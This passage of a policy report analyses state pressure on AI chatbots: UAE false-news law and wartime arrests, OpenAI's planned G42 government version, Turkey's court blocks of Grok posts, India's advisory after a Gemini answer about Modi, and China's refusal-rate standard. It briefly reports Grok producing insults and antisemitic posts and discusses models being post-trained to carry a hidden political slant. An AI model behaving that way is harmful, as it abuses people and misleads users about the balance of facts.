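Article 52 sets a basic penalty of at least one year in prison and a fine of at least 100,000 dirhams (about $27,000). These minimums rise to two years and 200,000 dirhams if the post turns public opinion against a state authority, or if the offence occurs during an epidemic, crisis, emergency or disaster. Criticism of a ministry therefore carries a heavier penalty if it persuades people, and in a crisis the heavier penalty applies even if nobody reads the post.

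Press accounts often present these figures as maximums. Lexis Middle East's *UAE* (2026), a summary of a Gulf News article, gives the penalty as "up to two years in prison". Gulf Today's *Up to Dhs200,000 fine and jail for spreading rumours and false news* (2022) has the same error in its headline, although the article itself reports the Public Prosecution's reading, which is that the law sets minimum terms of one and two years. The prosecutors' reading is correct, because Article 52 sets no maximum for the prison term or the fine, and Article 72 allows courts to apply any harsher penalty found in another law. A chatbot that repeated the newspapers' version would tell a user in Dubai that two years is the maximum sentence for a wartime post, when it is the minimum.

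People accused under Article 52 can sometimes avoid prison by settling. Under Article 67, prosecutors can drop a case before it reaches court if the accused pays at least half the minimum fine. For the basic offence, that half is 50,000 dirhams. Once the case is in court, the accused must pay at least double the minimum fine to settle. Even after a settlement, the Attorney General can ban the person from using the internet.

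Courts also seem to have some discretion in sentencing. Ahmed Abed (2026) reported in the newspaper Emarat Al Youm that a federal appeals court in Abu Dhabi had fined seven people 500,000 dirhams each for publishing false data that contradicted official figures. They had colluded to push up the price of poultry, and the court also convicted them under competition and commercial fraud laws. Abed's description of the offence closely follows Article 52, but his report mentions no prison sentence. This use of the law had nothing to do with politics, and shoppers have an interest in honest information about prices.

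### Mockery, protest and "illegal content"

Several other articles restrict political speech whether or not it is false.

| Article | Conduct | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Publishing ideas that aim to change the system of government or protest against its basic principles | Life imprisonment |
| 22 | Giving any person or organisation unauthorised information that would harm the state's interests, reputation or prestige | "Temporary imprisonment", length not stated |
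| 25 | Publishing material intended to mock, or damage the reputation of, the state, its institutions, its founding leaders or national public figures | Up to five years and up to 500,000 dirhams |
| 26 | Using the internet to organise or promote a demonstration without a permit | Prison, a fine of 200,000 to 1,000,000 dirhams, or both |
| 28 | Publishing material that offends a foreign country | At least six months, a fine of 100,000 to 500,000 dirhams, or both |

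Under Article 28, a user in Dubai who posts the Saudi flyer, which attacks the crown prince, may also have broken the law by offending a foreign country, though only the Attorney General can start such a case. A provider that wanted to obey Emirati law in full would therefore have to restrict criticism of other governments too, whether or not they are friendly to the UAE.

Article 22 could apply to what a user types rather than to the chatbot's answer. A civil servant who pastes an unpublished report into a chatbot for a summary gives it to a company that may have no right to see it. If the report would embarrass the ministry, uploading it might be enough to commit the offence. The penalty, "temporary imprisonment", is evidently serious, because other articles of the law set minimum terms of five, seven and ten years for it.

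The law also defines "illegal content", which officials can order a person or company to remove. This includes anything whose circulation in the UAE would harm the state's "interests" or its friendly relations with other countries, and anything that would "decrease the public's confidence" in how any government body does its job. An accurate report that ambulances arrived late would fit this last description, especially if its evidence was convincing. This restriction is further than most from what the three-part test allows.

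### Removal orders and appeals

Officials can order a person to correct or delete illegal content or false data. They can order an "information network broker", a category that includes social networks and search engines, to make such content unavailable to users. If other measures fail, they can order internet access providers to block access within the UAE to a website or account. The law does not mention chatbots, but one that searches the web does much the same job as a search engine, so officials would probably treat its provider as a broker.

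Officials can issue an order without a judge's approval. A company that objects has three working days to complain to the authorities. They have a week to respond, and silence counts as a rejection. The company then has another week to appeal to a federal court in Abu Dhabi. The court hears the appeal in private, and its decision, due within seven days, is final. In Egypt, by contrast, a blocking order goes to a court whether or not anyone objects.

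Under Article 64, the company must comply even while its complaint or appeal is pending. A conflicting duty under another law, a contract or a "code of conduct" is not a defence either, so a company that had joined the Global Network Initiative could not justify a refusal by citing the initiative's principles.

Refusing an order carries a fine of 300,000 to 1,000,000 dirhams (about $82,000 to $272,000), unless the company has "an acceptable excuse", which the law does not define. A large AI company could easily pay that, and would worry more about being blocked or about its local managers being penalised. Under Article 58, the person who actually runs a company faces the same penalty as the offender if they knew of the offence and contributed to it by neglecting a duty.

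### Site operators, bots and people abroad

Anyone who runs a website or account with the intention of committing or facilitating a crime faces at least a year in prison, a fine of 300,000 to 500,000 dirhams, or both. As in Egypt, the intention requirement should protect the company behind a general-purpose chatbot. Article 19 offers less protection because it does not mention intention. Under that article, whoever is responsible for a site that has posted anything contrary to official media content standards faces up to a year in prison.

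Article 54 comes closest to describing a chatbot. Under it, anyone who creates or modifies an "electronic robot" to spread false data in the UAE, or to enable others to spread it, faces up to two years in prison, a fine of up to a million dirhams, or both. The law defines an electronic robot as a program made to run automated tasks quickly and efficiently, which easily covers a chatbot, although the drafters were probably thinking of automated social media accounts. An ordinary provider does not intend to spread falsehoods, so the article should not apply to it. But the definition of false data includes anything misleading "in part", and a prosecutor might argue that a provider intended the result if it kept a model running after officials complained about its answers.

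Emirati law also reaches much further abroad than Egypt's, because Article 69 does not require the act to be a crime where it took place. It covers an offence committed abroad if the offence affects the country's security or "any of its interests", or if the offender is later found in the UAE and has not been extradited. The law classes most of the speech offences above, including Articles 25 and 52, as crimes against state security. An engineer in California who trains a model to answer questions about the ruling families freely is very unlikely to face an Emirati court, but the risk is somewhat higher if the engineer changes planes in Dubai.

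The Attorney General can also block a foreign website without going to court if there is evidence that its content amounts to one of these security offences.

One article has changed since the government published its English translation of the law. HAS Law Firm's *Combating Rumors and Cybercrimes* notes that a 2024 decree amended Article 21, on promoting terrorist groups.

### Arrests during the war with Iran

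The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran responded with strikes across the Gulf. From the first day, Emirati authorities told residents not to film damaged sites, share footage of interceptions or spread unverified information, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE arrests over misleading posts* (2026).

On 14 March the Attorney General ordered the arrest of ten people over videos that the state news agency called misleading and fabricated. Yet some of the videos contained real footage of air defences at work, according to the agency's own report, published in Aletihad as *UAE Attorney-General orders arrest of 10 defendants for expedited trial* (2026). The next day he ordered 25 more arrests, and all 35 people faced expedited trials. Officials divided the 25 into three groups, and the first had circulated authentic clips of missiles passing overhead, according to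 Arab Times' *25 Arrested in UAE Over Fake Videos and Pro-Iran Propaganda* (2026). Other allegations included glorifying military aggression against the country, according to Aletihad's *Attorney-General orders arrest of 25 defendants of various nationalities for expedited trial* (2026).

The police in Abu Dhabi made many more arrests. They announced 109 on 20 March, according to L'Orient Today's *Abu Dhabi police arrest over 100 for filming, posting 'misleading' info* (2026). The total later reached at least 375, according to *Criminalizing Truth* (2026), a joint statement by the Committee to Protect Journalists and other rights groups. The advocacy group Detained in Dubai reported that the authorities had jailed dozens of British citizens, according to Middle East Eye's *UAE arrests dozens of British citizens over online posts during Iran war* (2026). These figures cover arrests and detentions,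 and there is no comparable count of convictions.

The Public Prosecution also had several X accounts blocked, including one belonging to Al Arabiya, a television channel owned by the Saudi state. Meta restricted accounts in the UAE and Saudi Arabia at the governments' request, including the account of the Saudi rights group ALQST. A provider could not have predicted all of these targets from a list of known dissidents.

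### The government's security argument

Officials made two arguments, and the first, about defence, is much the better one. Footage of an interception can help an attacker locate air defences, and footage of damage can show whether a missile hit its target. The National's *UAE arrests 35 people for publishing misleading videos amid Iran attacks* (2026) quotes the accusation that the posts served to "harm national defence measures". This argument applies to true footage at least as much as to false footage. A temporary ban on publishing the positions of air defences while missiles are still falling could well pass the three-part test.

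The second argument is about panic and trust. The authorities had noticed a rise in manipulated videos and in old footage from other countries that people were passing off as current. Noura Al Kaabi, a minister of state, later said that the government had treated fake news as a security threat (Al Shouk, 2026, *Fake news treated as security threat during Iran war, says UAE minister*). False reports can kill people during an attack, for example by sending them towards danger. But the Attorney General also warned residents that images of real damage could distort people's impression of how safe the country was, although such images may instead make that impression more accurate.

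In November 2026 Mohammed Al Shehhi, who heads the secretariat of the National Media Authority, described a gentler approach to the same problem (Ali, 2026, *How AI helped the UAE fight fake news during recent attacks*). He said official teams issued verified updates in several languages within minutes of each incident, because people speculate when official sources are slow. If that worked as well as he suggests, it weakens the case for arresting people who posted genuine videos. The authority also used AI to find misleading posts "targeting the country's reputation", a much wider aim than keeping people safe.

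The rights groups argue that blanket criminal bans on recording attacks fail every part of the three-part test, and that victims may need the recordings as evidence of war crimes. They are right about blanket bans, but in their statement they say less about footage that helps an enemy aim, where the government's position is strongest.

A chatbot's answers raise both issues. If a user asks where the nearest air defence battery is, a provider has good reason not to help, wherever the user lives. If the user asks whether last night's strike hit a residential building, they may need the answer to decide where to sleep.

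### What Semafor reported about the G42 version

*OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026), published in Semafor on 6 February 2026, reported that OpenAI was working on a ChatGPT for the UAE with G42, an AI conglomerate based in Abu Dhabi. The article's claims rest on quite different sources, though readers have tended to treat them as a single claim.

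| Claim | Source in the article |
|---|---|
| OpenAI is designing a fine-tuned version for the Emirati government's own use | OpenAI officials |
| The version will accommodate the local language, political outlook and speech restrictions | People familiar with the matter |
| The UAE hopes the chatbot will project a political line consistent with the monarchy's | One person who worked on the project |
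| The version may come with content restrictions | None named |
| OpenAI will keep offering the global ChatGPT in the UAE, adjust it where Emirati law prohibits content, and tell users | None named |

OpenAI thus confirmed a government version of ChatGPT, but did not confirm that it would be monarchist. The person who described the UAE's hopes had worked on the project and was in a position to know them, but this is a single anonymous account of what a customer wanted. It does not establish that OpenAI agreed, and Semafor wrote that the parties were still working out the details.

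The hope is easy to believe. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the national security adviser and a brother of the president. The National Media Authority has set up a National Narrative Department to promote a clear account of the country's values and achievements. OpenAI also has reasons to be accommodating. MGX, an investment company backed by G42, bought OpenAI shares in October 2025, and Semafor reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, might seek money from Abu Dhabi again as he tried to raise another $50 billion. The same circle of people could therefore be OpenAI's partner, customer and investor, and also influence the enforcement of speech laws, though none of this proves that OpenAI accepted political conditions.

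According to Semafor, OpenAI localizes ChatGPT through post-training because training a separate model from scratch would cost too much. This is a reasonable way to teach a model the Emirati dialect, but it is more worrying for political content, because it may change the emphasis of many answers without causing any refusals.

There is no public sign that the government version has launched. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes four agreements that OpenAI signed in Abu Dhabi on 2 November 2026. One covers a system that helps officials check permit applications against government rules, which Abu Dhabi already uses for food imports. Another is a five-year agreement with Inception42, a G42 subsidiary, to bring OpenAI's models to government, businesses and schools. *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* (Essaid, 2026)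 reports that an Abu Dhabi official dated the partnership to early 2026, when Semafor's article also appeared. However, a permit checker is a different product from a national chatbot, and the matching dates don't show that the two belong to the same project.

The agreements do matter for privacy. The permit system runs on computers inside the UAE. If OpenAI or G42 also stored conversations there, Emirati officials could demand them from local staff, as Chinese authorities did with Yahoo's email records. Processing data in a country doesn't require storing it there, so the contract terms on storage would matter more to users than any general promise about privacy.

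### OpenAI's two sets of promises

OpenAI published its approach to localization on the day Semafor's article appeared. The document mentions a pilot for students in Estonia and unnamed projects with other countries, but not the UAE. It contains two sets of rules, and most of what can be asked of a government version depends on the difference between them.

The first set consists of "red lines", which apply to every deployment, including those OpenAI builds with governments:

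1. OpenAI will not allow its models to enable severe harms, such as violence, terrorism, persecution or mass surveillance.
2. It will not allow anyone to use them for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation", for undermining human autonomy, or for eroding participation in civic processes.
3. It is committed to safeguarding people's privacy in their interactions with AI.

The first red line would seem to forbid Emirati police from using an OpenAI model to search social media for people who mock the country's leaders. Nothing published links OpenAI's models to the monitoring that Al Shehhi described. The second red line is harder to apply, because OpenAI does not define manipulation or civic participation there. Using a model to help a press officer draft a speech praising the president is normal office work. A model in every school that presented the government's opinions as settled fact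 would look much more like large-scale manipulation. Reasonable people at OpenAI could disagree about many cases between these two.

The second set applies when OpenAI provides a product directly to consumers, as it does with the ordinary ChatGPT:

1. People should have easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information.
2. OpenAI may adapt how an answer sounds in a given country, but not its "substance or balance of facts".
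3. Each response will identify any content OpenAI has omitted for legal reasons, giving the type of information and the rationale, without revealing the content itself. OpenAI will also identify any information it has added.

These promises are unusually specific. By comparison, Google's notice in China said that some results were missing, but not what kind. The rule about added information is also useful, because an Emirati correction order could require a company to display the official version as well as remove another. The first promise would be the hardest to keep in wartime, when reports about which districts are dangerous may be critical to safety but contradict official announcements.

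### Whether a government version escapes the second set

On the published wording, the G42 version probably falls outside OpenAI's consumer principles. OpenAI officials described it as a tool for the government's use, so OpenAI would not be providing it directly to consumers. The October 2025 Model Spec supports this reading. OpenAI encourages the administrators of organisations' ChatGPT subscriptions to follow the consumer principles but does not require it, and tells users that they can always get "a transparent experience" from its consumer products.

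There is a fair argument for this exemption. A bank may want its chatbot to discuss only banking, and a ministry may want drafts that follow its policies. Civil servants know whom they work for, and they can use the ordinary ChatGPT on their own phones. If only government staff use the government version, the lack of a promise about objectivity does limited harm.

The argument weakens as the audience grows. If a ministry offered the same model through a public information service, residents would use it much as consumers use ChatGPT, but the ministry would be the provider. Pupils whose school issued them the model could not easily choose another. In both cases the second set would still not apply as written, because it depends on who supplies the product, not on who reads the answers. The main protection against a hidden political slant would then be the red line on manipulation, which is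 much vaguer than the promise about the balance of facts.

OpenAI could close much of this gap by extending the notice rule to any localized model that the general public or schoolchildren use. A government that only wants the model to handle the local dialect better would have little reason to object.

### The exception for legal compliance

Under the October 2025 Model Spec, localization may not override the firmer principles, except to comply with the law. The February 2026 statement makes the corresponding promise without that exception. On its face, the newer text therefore forbids OpenAI from changing the balance of facts in the consumer ChatGPT, even when a law requires it.

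That reading goes too far. In the next promise of the same statement, OpenAI explains how it will label content it omits "due to legal requirements", so it plainly expects to omit some. The two promises fit together best if a law can make the model omit or add content, as long as the change is labelled, but can't make it present a distorted account as its own. Under the Model Spec's wording alone, OpenAI could argue that legal compliance permits the distortion too, although it would still have to be transparent with users about any significant change.

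The February statement is the better rule for users, but OpenAI has not explained whether it replaces the exception or just summarises the Spec more loosely. OpenAI describes the Spec as the document that sets out how its models should behave, which gives a lawyer some reason to prefer the Spec's wording. OpenAI also revises the Spec continually, so it will matter which version applies on the day of an Emirati order.

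OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, does not resolve this. It repeats the company's earlier promise about objectivity, which covers only system messages, but Semafor reports that OpenAI localizes through post-training. The February promise is more useful here because it covers localization by any method.

### A notice that would keep the promise

Suppose a missile attack damages a power station near Abu Dhabi. Officials announce that the station is working normally, while news agencies publish pictures of the damage. The authorities order OpenAI to stop showing reports that contradict the announcement and to display the announcement instead. A user of the ordinary ChatGPT then asks what happened to the station and whether it is safe to stay nearby. The answer could begin like this:

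> This answer leaves out news reports and pictures about the power station's condition. A UAE authority ordered us to withhold them under Federal Decree-Law 34 of 2021, which restricts reports that contradict official announcements. The same order requires us to include the government statement marked below. We have not removed any safety advice.

The first sentence gives the type of information removed, and the second gives the reason, as OpenAI's promise requires. The third identifies what was added. Naming the order goes beyond the promise, but it lets the user distinguish a government's decision from a company's cautious guess about the law. The decree-law's articles on these orders do not forbid a recipient from disclosing one.

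Semafor gave a different example, in which ChatGPT tells a user who asks about gay rights that the request violates the country's law. This would be a poor model for the UAE because Article 52 punishes publishing and sharing, not asking. The message would often be wrong, and it could frighten people away from questions they are free to ask.

The notice for the power station lets the user infer that contradictory reports exist, and a suspicious official could object that this alone reduces confidence in the government. OpenAI could avoid the objection by writing only that "some information is unavailable in your country", but that would break its promise to give the type of information withheld and the reason.

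In the rest of the answer, ChatGPT should say the government has announced that the station is working normally. If it stated this as fact, it would contradict the withheld pictures, and a notice at the top would not fix that. It should then give the advice on shelter and power cuts in full.

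## Turkey, India and China: government orders to chatbots

Turkey, India and China have all put official pressure on chatbots, but at different stages. A Turkish court blocked posts that Grok had written. After a dispute over one answer from Google's chatbot Gemini, India's technology ministry told companies to get permission before releasing unreliable models. China requires models to be tested before public release, and its technical standard gives the percentage of sensitive questions that a model should refuse.

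### Turkey's order against Grok

On 9 July 2025 an Ankara court, the 7th Criminal Judgeship of Peace, blocked access to some of Grok's posts, according to Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025). Grok, which Elon Musk's company xAI develops, replies publicly when users mention it on X. UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency, cited a pro-government Turkish channel's report that Grok had made vulgar remarks about President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and his late mother. Other media reported derogatory comments about Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey, and the authorities also alleged insults to religious values. The cyber law expert Yaman Akdeniz said officials had identified about 50 posts, according to Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025).

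The blocking request relied on Turkey's internet law and a claimed threat to public order. Prosecutors separately opened a criminal investigation under laws that punish such insults with up to four years in prison. It is not obvious who the defendant would be when a user provokes a model into swearing at a president.

The court order was narrower than the Saudi orders of 2026, since it blocked particular posts and left the rest of Grok available. Few people lost anything they needed. The UN Human Rights Committee's view that insult alone does not justify a penalty still counts against the criminal investigation. The order did not cover Grok's future answers, but a threat from the transport minister gave the company a reason to change them. He said that Turkey had not yet banned Grok completely but would do so if necessary, and that officials would discuss the matter with X.

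xAI's public response said little about Turkey. Reuters could not immediately reach X or Musk for comment. Global Voices quotes an official statement that xAI was "actively working to remove inappropriate posts" and had acted against hate speech. The quoted statement mentions neither Erdoğan nor the court. Grok was also under criticism at the time for antisemitic posts and praise of Hitler, so xAI may have been responding mainly to that. Global Voices asked Grok itself, which replied that it was still available to Turkish users "with a bit more caution". This is weak evidence of a policy change, since models' accounts of their own rules are unreliable. Sending the same prompts from Turkey and from another country would have been a better check.

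On 11 September the Turkish censorship monitor EngelliWeb reported that a court had ordered a block on Grok's entire X account, a much broader restriction than the first order, according to bne IntelliNews' *Turkey blocks access to Grok's X account*. Bianet reported that the court relied on Article 8/A of Law 5651, which allows restrictions to protect national security and public order. The court had not yet been identified. When Bianet published its article, X had not enforced the order and the account remained accessible in Turkey.

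If X had enforced it, Turkish users would have lost Grok's public replies about football and cooking along with those about Erdoğan. That is hard to reconcile with the requirement to use the least intrusive means, especially since a court had already picked out individual posts in the July order.

### India's advisory after Gemini's answer about Modi

In early 2024 a user asked Gemini whether India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, was a fascist. The Wire, an Indian news site, reported that Gemini had answered yes but had been evasive about Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelenskyy. The German data protection blog datenschutz notizen quoted a more careful answer, in which Gemini wrote that Modi had been "accused of implementing policies some experts have characterised as fascist". That answer reports an accusation, and readers could check whether experts had made it. The complaint about unequal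 treatment was more reasonable, but Google could have addressed it by having Gemini answer the question in the same way for all three men.

Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the junior technology minister, responded on X within 12 hours. He accused Google of "direct violations" of Rule 3(1)(b) of India's rules for online intermediaries and of several provisions of the criminal code. The rule lists material that intermediaries must try to stop their users from posting. It is an awkward fit for a chatbot, because Google's own model wrote the answer.

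On 1 March the ministry issued an advisory requiring companies to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-tested" or "unreliable" AI models to Indian users, according to the Internet Governance Project (2024). Companies also had to label the models as fallible, warn users through a consent pop-up, and embed metadata in AI-generated content so that it could be traced. Nachiappan adds in *India's Nimble AI Approach* (2024) that the ministry told platforms to guard against bias.

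The permission rule was very broad, since every language model is unreliable to some degree. The advisory did not define key terms such as "untested" or "Indian Internet", and the minister's later comments differed from its text, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A company could not be sure whether it needed permission, so the rule may not have met the first condition of the three-part test.

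The ministry replaced the advisory on 15 March. The law firm AZB & Partners, in *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024), presumes that the ministry was responding to industry concerns. The new version dropped the permission requirement and the status reports companies had been told to submit, but kept the labelling requirement. Another law firm, Saraf and Partners, says the new version also widened the range of content platforms had to prevent, from material that broke the intermediary rules to material unlawful under any applicable law.

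Nachiappan treats the quick reversal as a sign of the government's agility. The revision helped start-ups by removing the need for permission to launch a model, which might have taken months. But it also extended the control on models' output, which matters more to someone asking about Modi. Google faced a minister's accusation and an advisory addressed to the whole industry, either of which could make a company more cautious about political answers, and it had no order to appeal against.

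India's later removal system, the Sahyog portal, which X is fighting in court, covers material that is already online. It could therefore be applied more easily to a public reply by Grok than to a private answer from Gemini.

### What a chatbot must pass in China

China regulates chatbots before launch. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect in August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Under Article 17, a provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. A technical document from March 2024 set out what the assessment should cover, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards.

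The current version is *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. It took effect on 1 November 2025. Baidu, DeepSeek, Alibaba's cloud company and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft it.

The standard lists 31 risks, from racial discrimination to the disclosure of trade secrets. Eight of them come under violating "socialist core values". These include inciting people to subvert state power, harming the national image, and spreading "false and harmful information", which works much like a false-news law written into a product specification. A provider prepares for the assessment in roughly this order:

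1. It samples each source of training data before collecting it, and again afterwards. If more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the provider may not use the source.
2. It filters all the remaining data with keywords, classification models or human checks. The keyword library should contain at least 10,000 entries, with at least 200 for each of the eight core-values risks, and the provider should update it weekly.
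3. It writes at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks, and updates them monthly.
4. It writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer.
5. It tests the data and the model against the thresholds below.

| Test | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items for each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
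| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of the 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

The 5 per cent limit on data sources and the 90 per cent requirement for answers are in the standard's main text, while the refusal rates are in an appendix marked "for reference". *GB/T 45654-2025* (2025), a commercial listing that uses the standard's official number, classifies the whole document as recommended. According to the introduction to the English translation, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, it is unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter measures while Chinese companies compete so fiercely. Still, the drafters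 wrote the standard to support registration, so a company that wants approval has a strong reason to meet even the recommended numbers.

The 5 per cent limit on data sources may do the most lasting damage to a model's knowledge. A source can be an entire web domain, so if one article in fifteen on a foreign newspaper's site counted as harming China's national image, the provider would have to discard the whole site, including its science and sports pages. This part of the standard is also old and settled, since a draft from October 2023 already contained the limit and the 31 risks, according to Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*. People in other countries can download many Chinese models, which will reflect any gaps in their training data.

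The test also includes questions that a model should answer. These must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, so a provider can't pass by making its model refuse everything about China. A bank of 500 questions needs only 20 on each subject, though, so a model could refuse all 20 about the political system, answer everything else, and pass with a refusal rate of 4 per cent.

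When the model answers, it must also avoid the 31 risks, so the safest answer to a question about the political system will often be the official one. The standard therefore discourages models from refusing to answer questions on some political subjects, but it does not make candid answers any safer.

Providers must tell users about the service's limitations and the models behind it, but the transparency rules do not require them to explain why the model refused a particular question. They must also monitor what users type, announce that they will suspend service to people who repeatedly enter illegal or unhealthy material, and carry out those suspensions. Someone who keeps asking about a forbidden subject could lose access to the chatbot for all other uses too.

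### Foreign chatbots and Apple's Chinese supplier

A foreign company could in principle build the keyword lists, train its chatbot to make the required refusals, and register it. It would then be censoring in far more detail than Google did on google.cn, and it would also have to monitor Chinese users' conversations. Few Western companies would want to defend that to their staff or to legislators at home. The authorities can also use the national firewall to block services that do not register.

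Chinese rules are only part of the reason some American chatbots are unavailable in mainland China. OpenAI and Anthropic also choose not to offer theirs there. Anthropic lists breaches of its supported-region policy among its reasons for suspending or closing accounts, so a person in Shanghai who gets past the firewall with a VPN may still lose access.

Apple chose a local supplier, Alibaba, for the version of Apple Intelligence it is introducing in China, so it does not have to train its own model to pass the Chinese refusal tests. Alibaba knows the tests well because its cloud company helped write them.

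Even so, Apple chose the supplier and puts the features on its phones, so it shares responsibility for the refusals. It could at least tell customers when a Chinese legal requirement has restricted an answer. The standard's transparency rules don't forbid such a notice, though a regulator might object.

### The Oversight Board's requests to 16 agencies

Outsiders can read reports of Turkey's court order and the text of China's standard. Private requests from officials to AI companies are much harder to find. In 2026 the Oversight Board used freedom of information laws to ask 16 agencies in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom about such requests. *Government Influence on AI Chatbots is a Black Box. That Must Change* (Asare-Kyei, 2026) describes the results. Afia Asantewaa Asare-Kyei is a member of the Board, which Meta created and funds, though Meta had no role in the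 research.

The Board asked whether each agency had contacted model companies to do any of the following:

- obtain users' prompts, or aggregate data about them
- obtain the models' responses
- have a model produce, or not produce, specific information
- have a model promote or avoid particular opinions, perspectives or factual claims

It also asked for the legal basis and examples of any such contact. No agency supplied the information, but their reasons differed considerably.

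Twelve agencies said they did not have the information or a relevant policy: all six Brazilian agencies, including the Supreme Federal Court and the Federal Police; Germany's Federal Network Agency; three Indian ministries; and Britain's Home Office and communications regulator, Ofcom.

Three others gave legal reasons for not answering. India's Election Commission cited commercial confidence, trade secrets and intellectual property, and refused again on appeal. London's Metropolitan Police said it had no relevant policy but would neither confirm nor deny holding the other information requested, for reasons that included national security and criminal investigations. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said that answering would cost more than the statutory limit, and did not reply when the Board narrowed its request. South Africa's communications department gave no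 formal response.

Asare-Kyei writes that the agencies "all declined" the requests, which is too strong for the first twelve. An agency that has never contacted OpenAI can only reply that it has no records. A reply that it has no policy is different, because officials can telephone a company without one, and the article does not identify which agencies gave which answer. The most surprising reply came from India's technology ministry, which had issued the advisories of March 2024. It may have read the questions as covering only requests about specific outputs, or contacts with individual companies.

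The three legal refusals do not prove that anything is being hidden. The police routinely decline to confirm whether they hold investigative records. The Election Commission's answer is more suggestive, because claiming trade secrets in records that do not exist would be odd. Still, an official could have chosen that exemption without searching the files.

The Board chose the five countries partly because social networks had reported government demands there and partly because their information laws were workable. The choice was sensible, but it left out Saudi Arabia, Egypt, the UAE, Turkey and China, so the replies cannot be used to estimate how often officials there contact model companies.

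### What AI companies count

The companies could fill this gap by publishing the demands they receive. They report some demands for user data but disclose very little about demands to change what a model says. OpenAI and Anthropic both published figures for the second half of 2025.

| July to December 2025 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Demands for prompts, responses or other content | 75 | 2 |
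| Of these, demands where the company gave data | 62 | 2 |
| Accounts affected by those content demands | 84 accounts disclosed | 8 accounts |
| Demands for other data, such as names and payment details | 224 | 20 |
| Of these, demands where the company gave data | 146 | 7 |
| Worldwide count of demands to change or restrict output | None published | None published |

OpenAI says it received 13 demands for content in the second half of 2024. Its *Trust & transparency* lists 146 for the first half of 2026, about eleven times as many, though ChatGPT also gained many users in that time. Anthropic reported no demands of any kind in the first half of 2025.

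Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic breaks its 2025 figures down by country, so readers cannot tell an American fraud investigation from a demand for a dissident's conversations. Both companies report American national security requests separately and only in wide ranges, because US law does not allow exact figures. OpenAI's range for late 2025 was 0 to 249.

OpenAI received no orders from EU member states in 2025 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, according to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*. The count covers binding orders to act against illegal content or to provide information, but not informal requests or orders from countries outside the EU.

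Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only some features of its chatbot, Claude, and notes that the EU's forms do not always suit such a service. It says Anthropic and its search provider restrict answers by blocking web addresses that contain illegal material or break Anthropic's policies, with child abuse material as the main example. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* also lists blocking search results among the company's enforcement measures and legal requirements among the factors it considers. Blocking child abuse material is plainly right, but the same tool could hide a Saudi human rights group's website, and users would need separate figures to find out whether this had happened.

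Google and Meta have published counts of government demands for much longer, with breakdowns by country. Google reports demands for account data and content removal, and Meta reports demands for user data and restrictions under local law. These categories suit email accounts, search results and posts, but they are little help in judging pressure on Gemini or Meta AI unless the company separately counts demands involving chatbot conversations and changes to a model's answers. Asare-Kyei concludes that AI companies generally give only basic information about the demands they receive and how they respond.

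### OpenAI's rules for restriction requests

OpenAI has published a policy on government requests to remove or restrict content, which took effect on 1 January 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). Governments must make these requests in writing from an official email address, explain the legal basis, and identify the content unambiguously. OpenAI then considers whether the content breaks its own terms, whether the legal basis is sound, and how compliance would affect users' human rights before deciding "whether and to what extent" to remove the content.

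OpenAI's policy is close to what the Global Network Initiative asks of its members. It goes beyond Yahoo's old procedure, which checked whether a demand was official but not why it was made. A phone call from a ministry would not satisfy the policy. OpenAI can also cite the human rights assessment as a reason to refuse a demand that is valid under local law.

OpenAI's policy works best for existing content, such as a shared conversation or a custom chatbot in its store. A Turkish court order telling ChatGPT to stop insulting Erdoğan would not identify any such content. On a strict reading of the policy, OpenAI should send the order back, but it might instead treat the order as a general legal requirement and change the model. The policy does not explain how OpenAI would decide.

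OpenAI's promise to notify users is also weaker for restrictions than for data demands. OpenAI tells users before giving a government their data, unless the law forbids this or there are exceptional circumstances such as an emergency. It only reserves the right to tell them about a government's demand for a restriction. Its separate promise to label legally required omissions in consumer products partly makes up for this, but the labels don't show how many demands the company has received or which governments sent them.

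Publishing a count of government removal requests should not be difficult for OpenAI. According to its *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* help page, governments can submit these requests through the same online portal it uses for data demands, so the company should already have most of the records it needs.

### Demands for prompts

A government demand for a user's prompts can harm the user more than a missing answer does, as Shi Tao's case showed with email. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) summarises a discussion among Global Network Initiative members about what AI companies hold. Besides account details, the companies may keep prompts, whole conversations and information they have inferred about the user. An AI agent with access to someone's email or browser may also collect private messages, screenshots and passwords. Governments can obtain only what a company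 has kept, and identifying the user depends on whether the company can link the data to a person.

Investigators can also start with a prompt and ask the chatbot company who wrote it. In a recent American case, a ChatGPT user shared some prompts in an anonymous chat with an undercover officer, and the government asked OpenAI to identify the user. The case concerned child safety, and Abdalla considers the request appropriately narrow. But police in another country could use the same method to ask who had requested a flyer criticising the crown prince.

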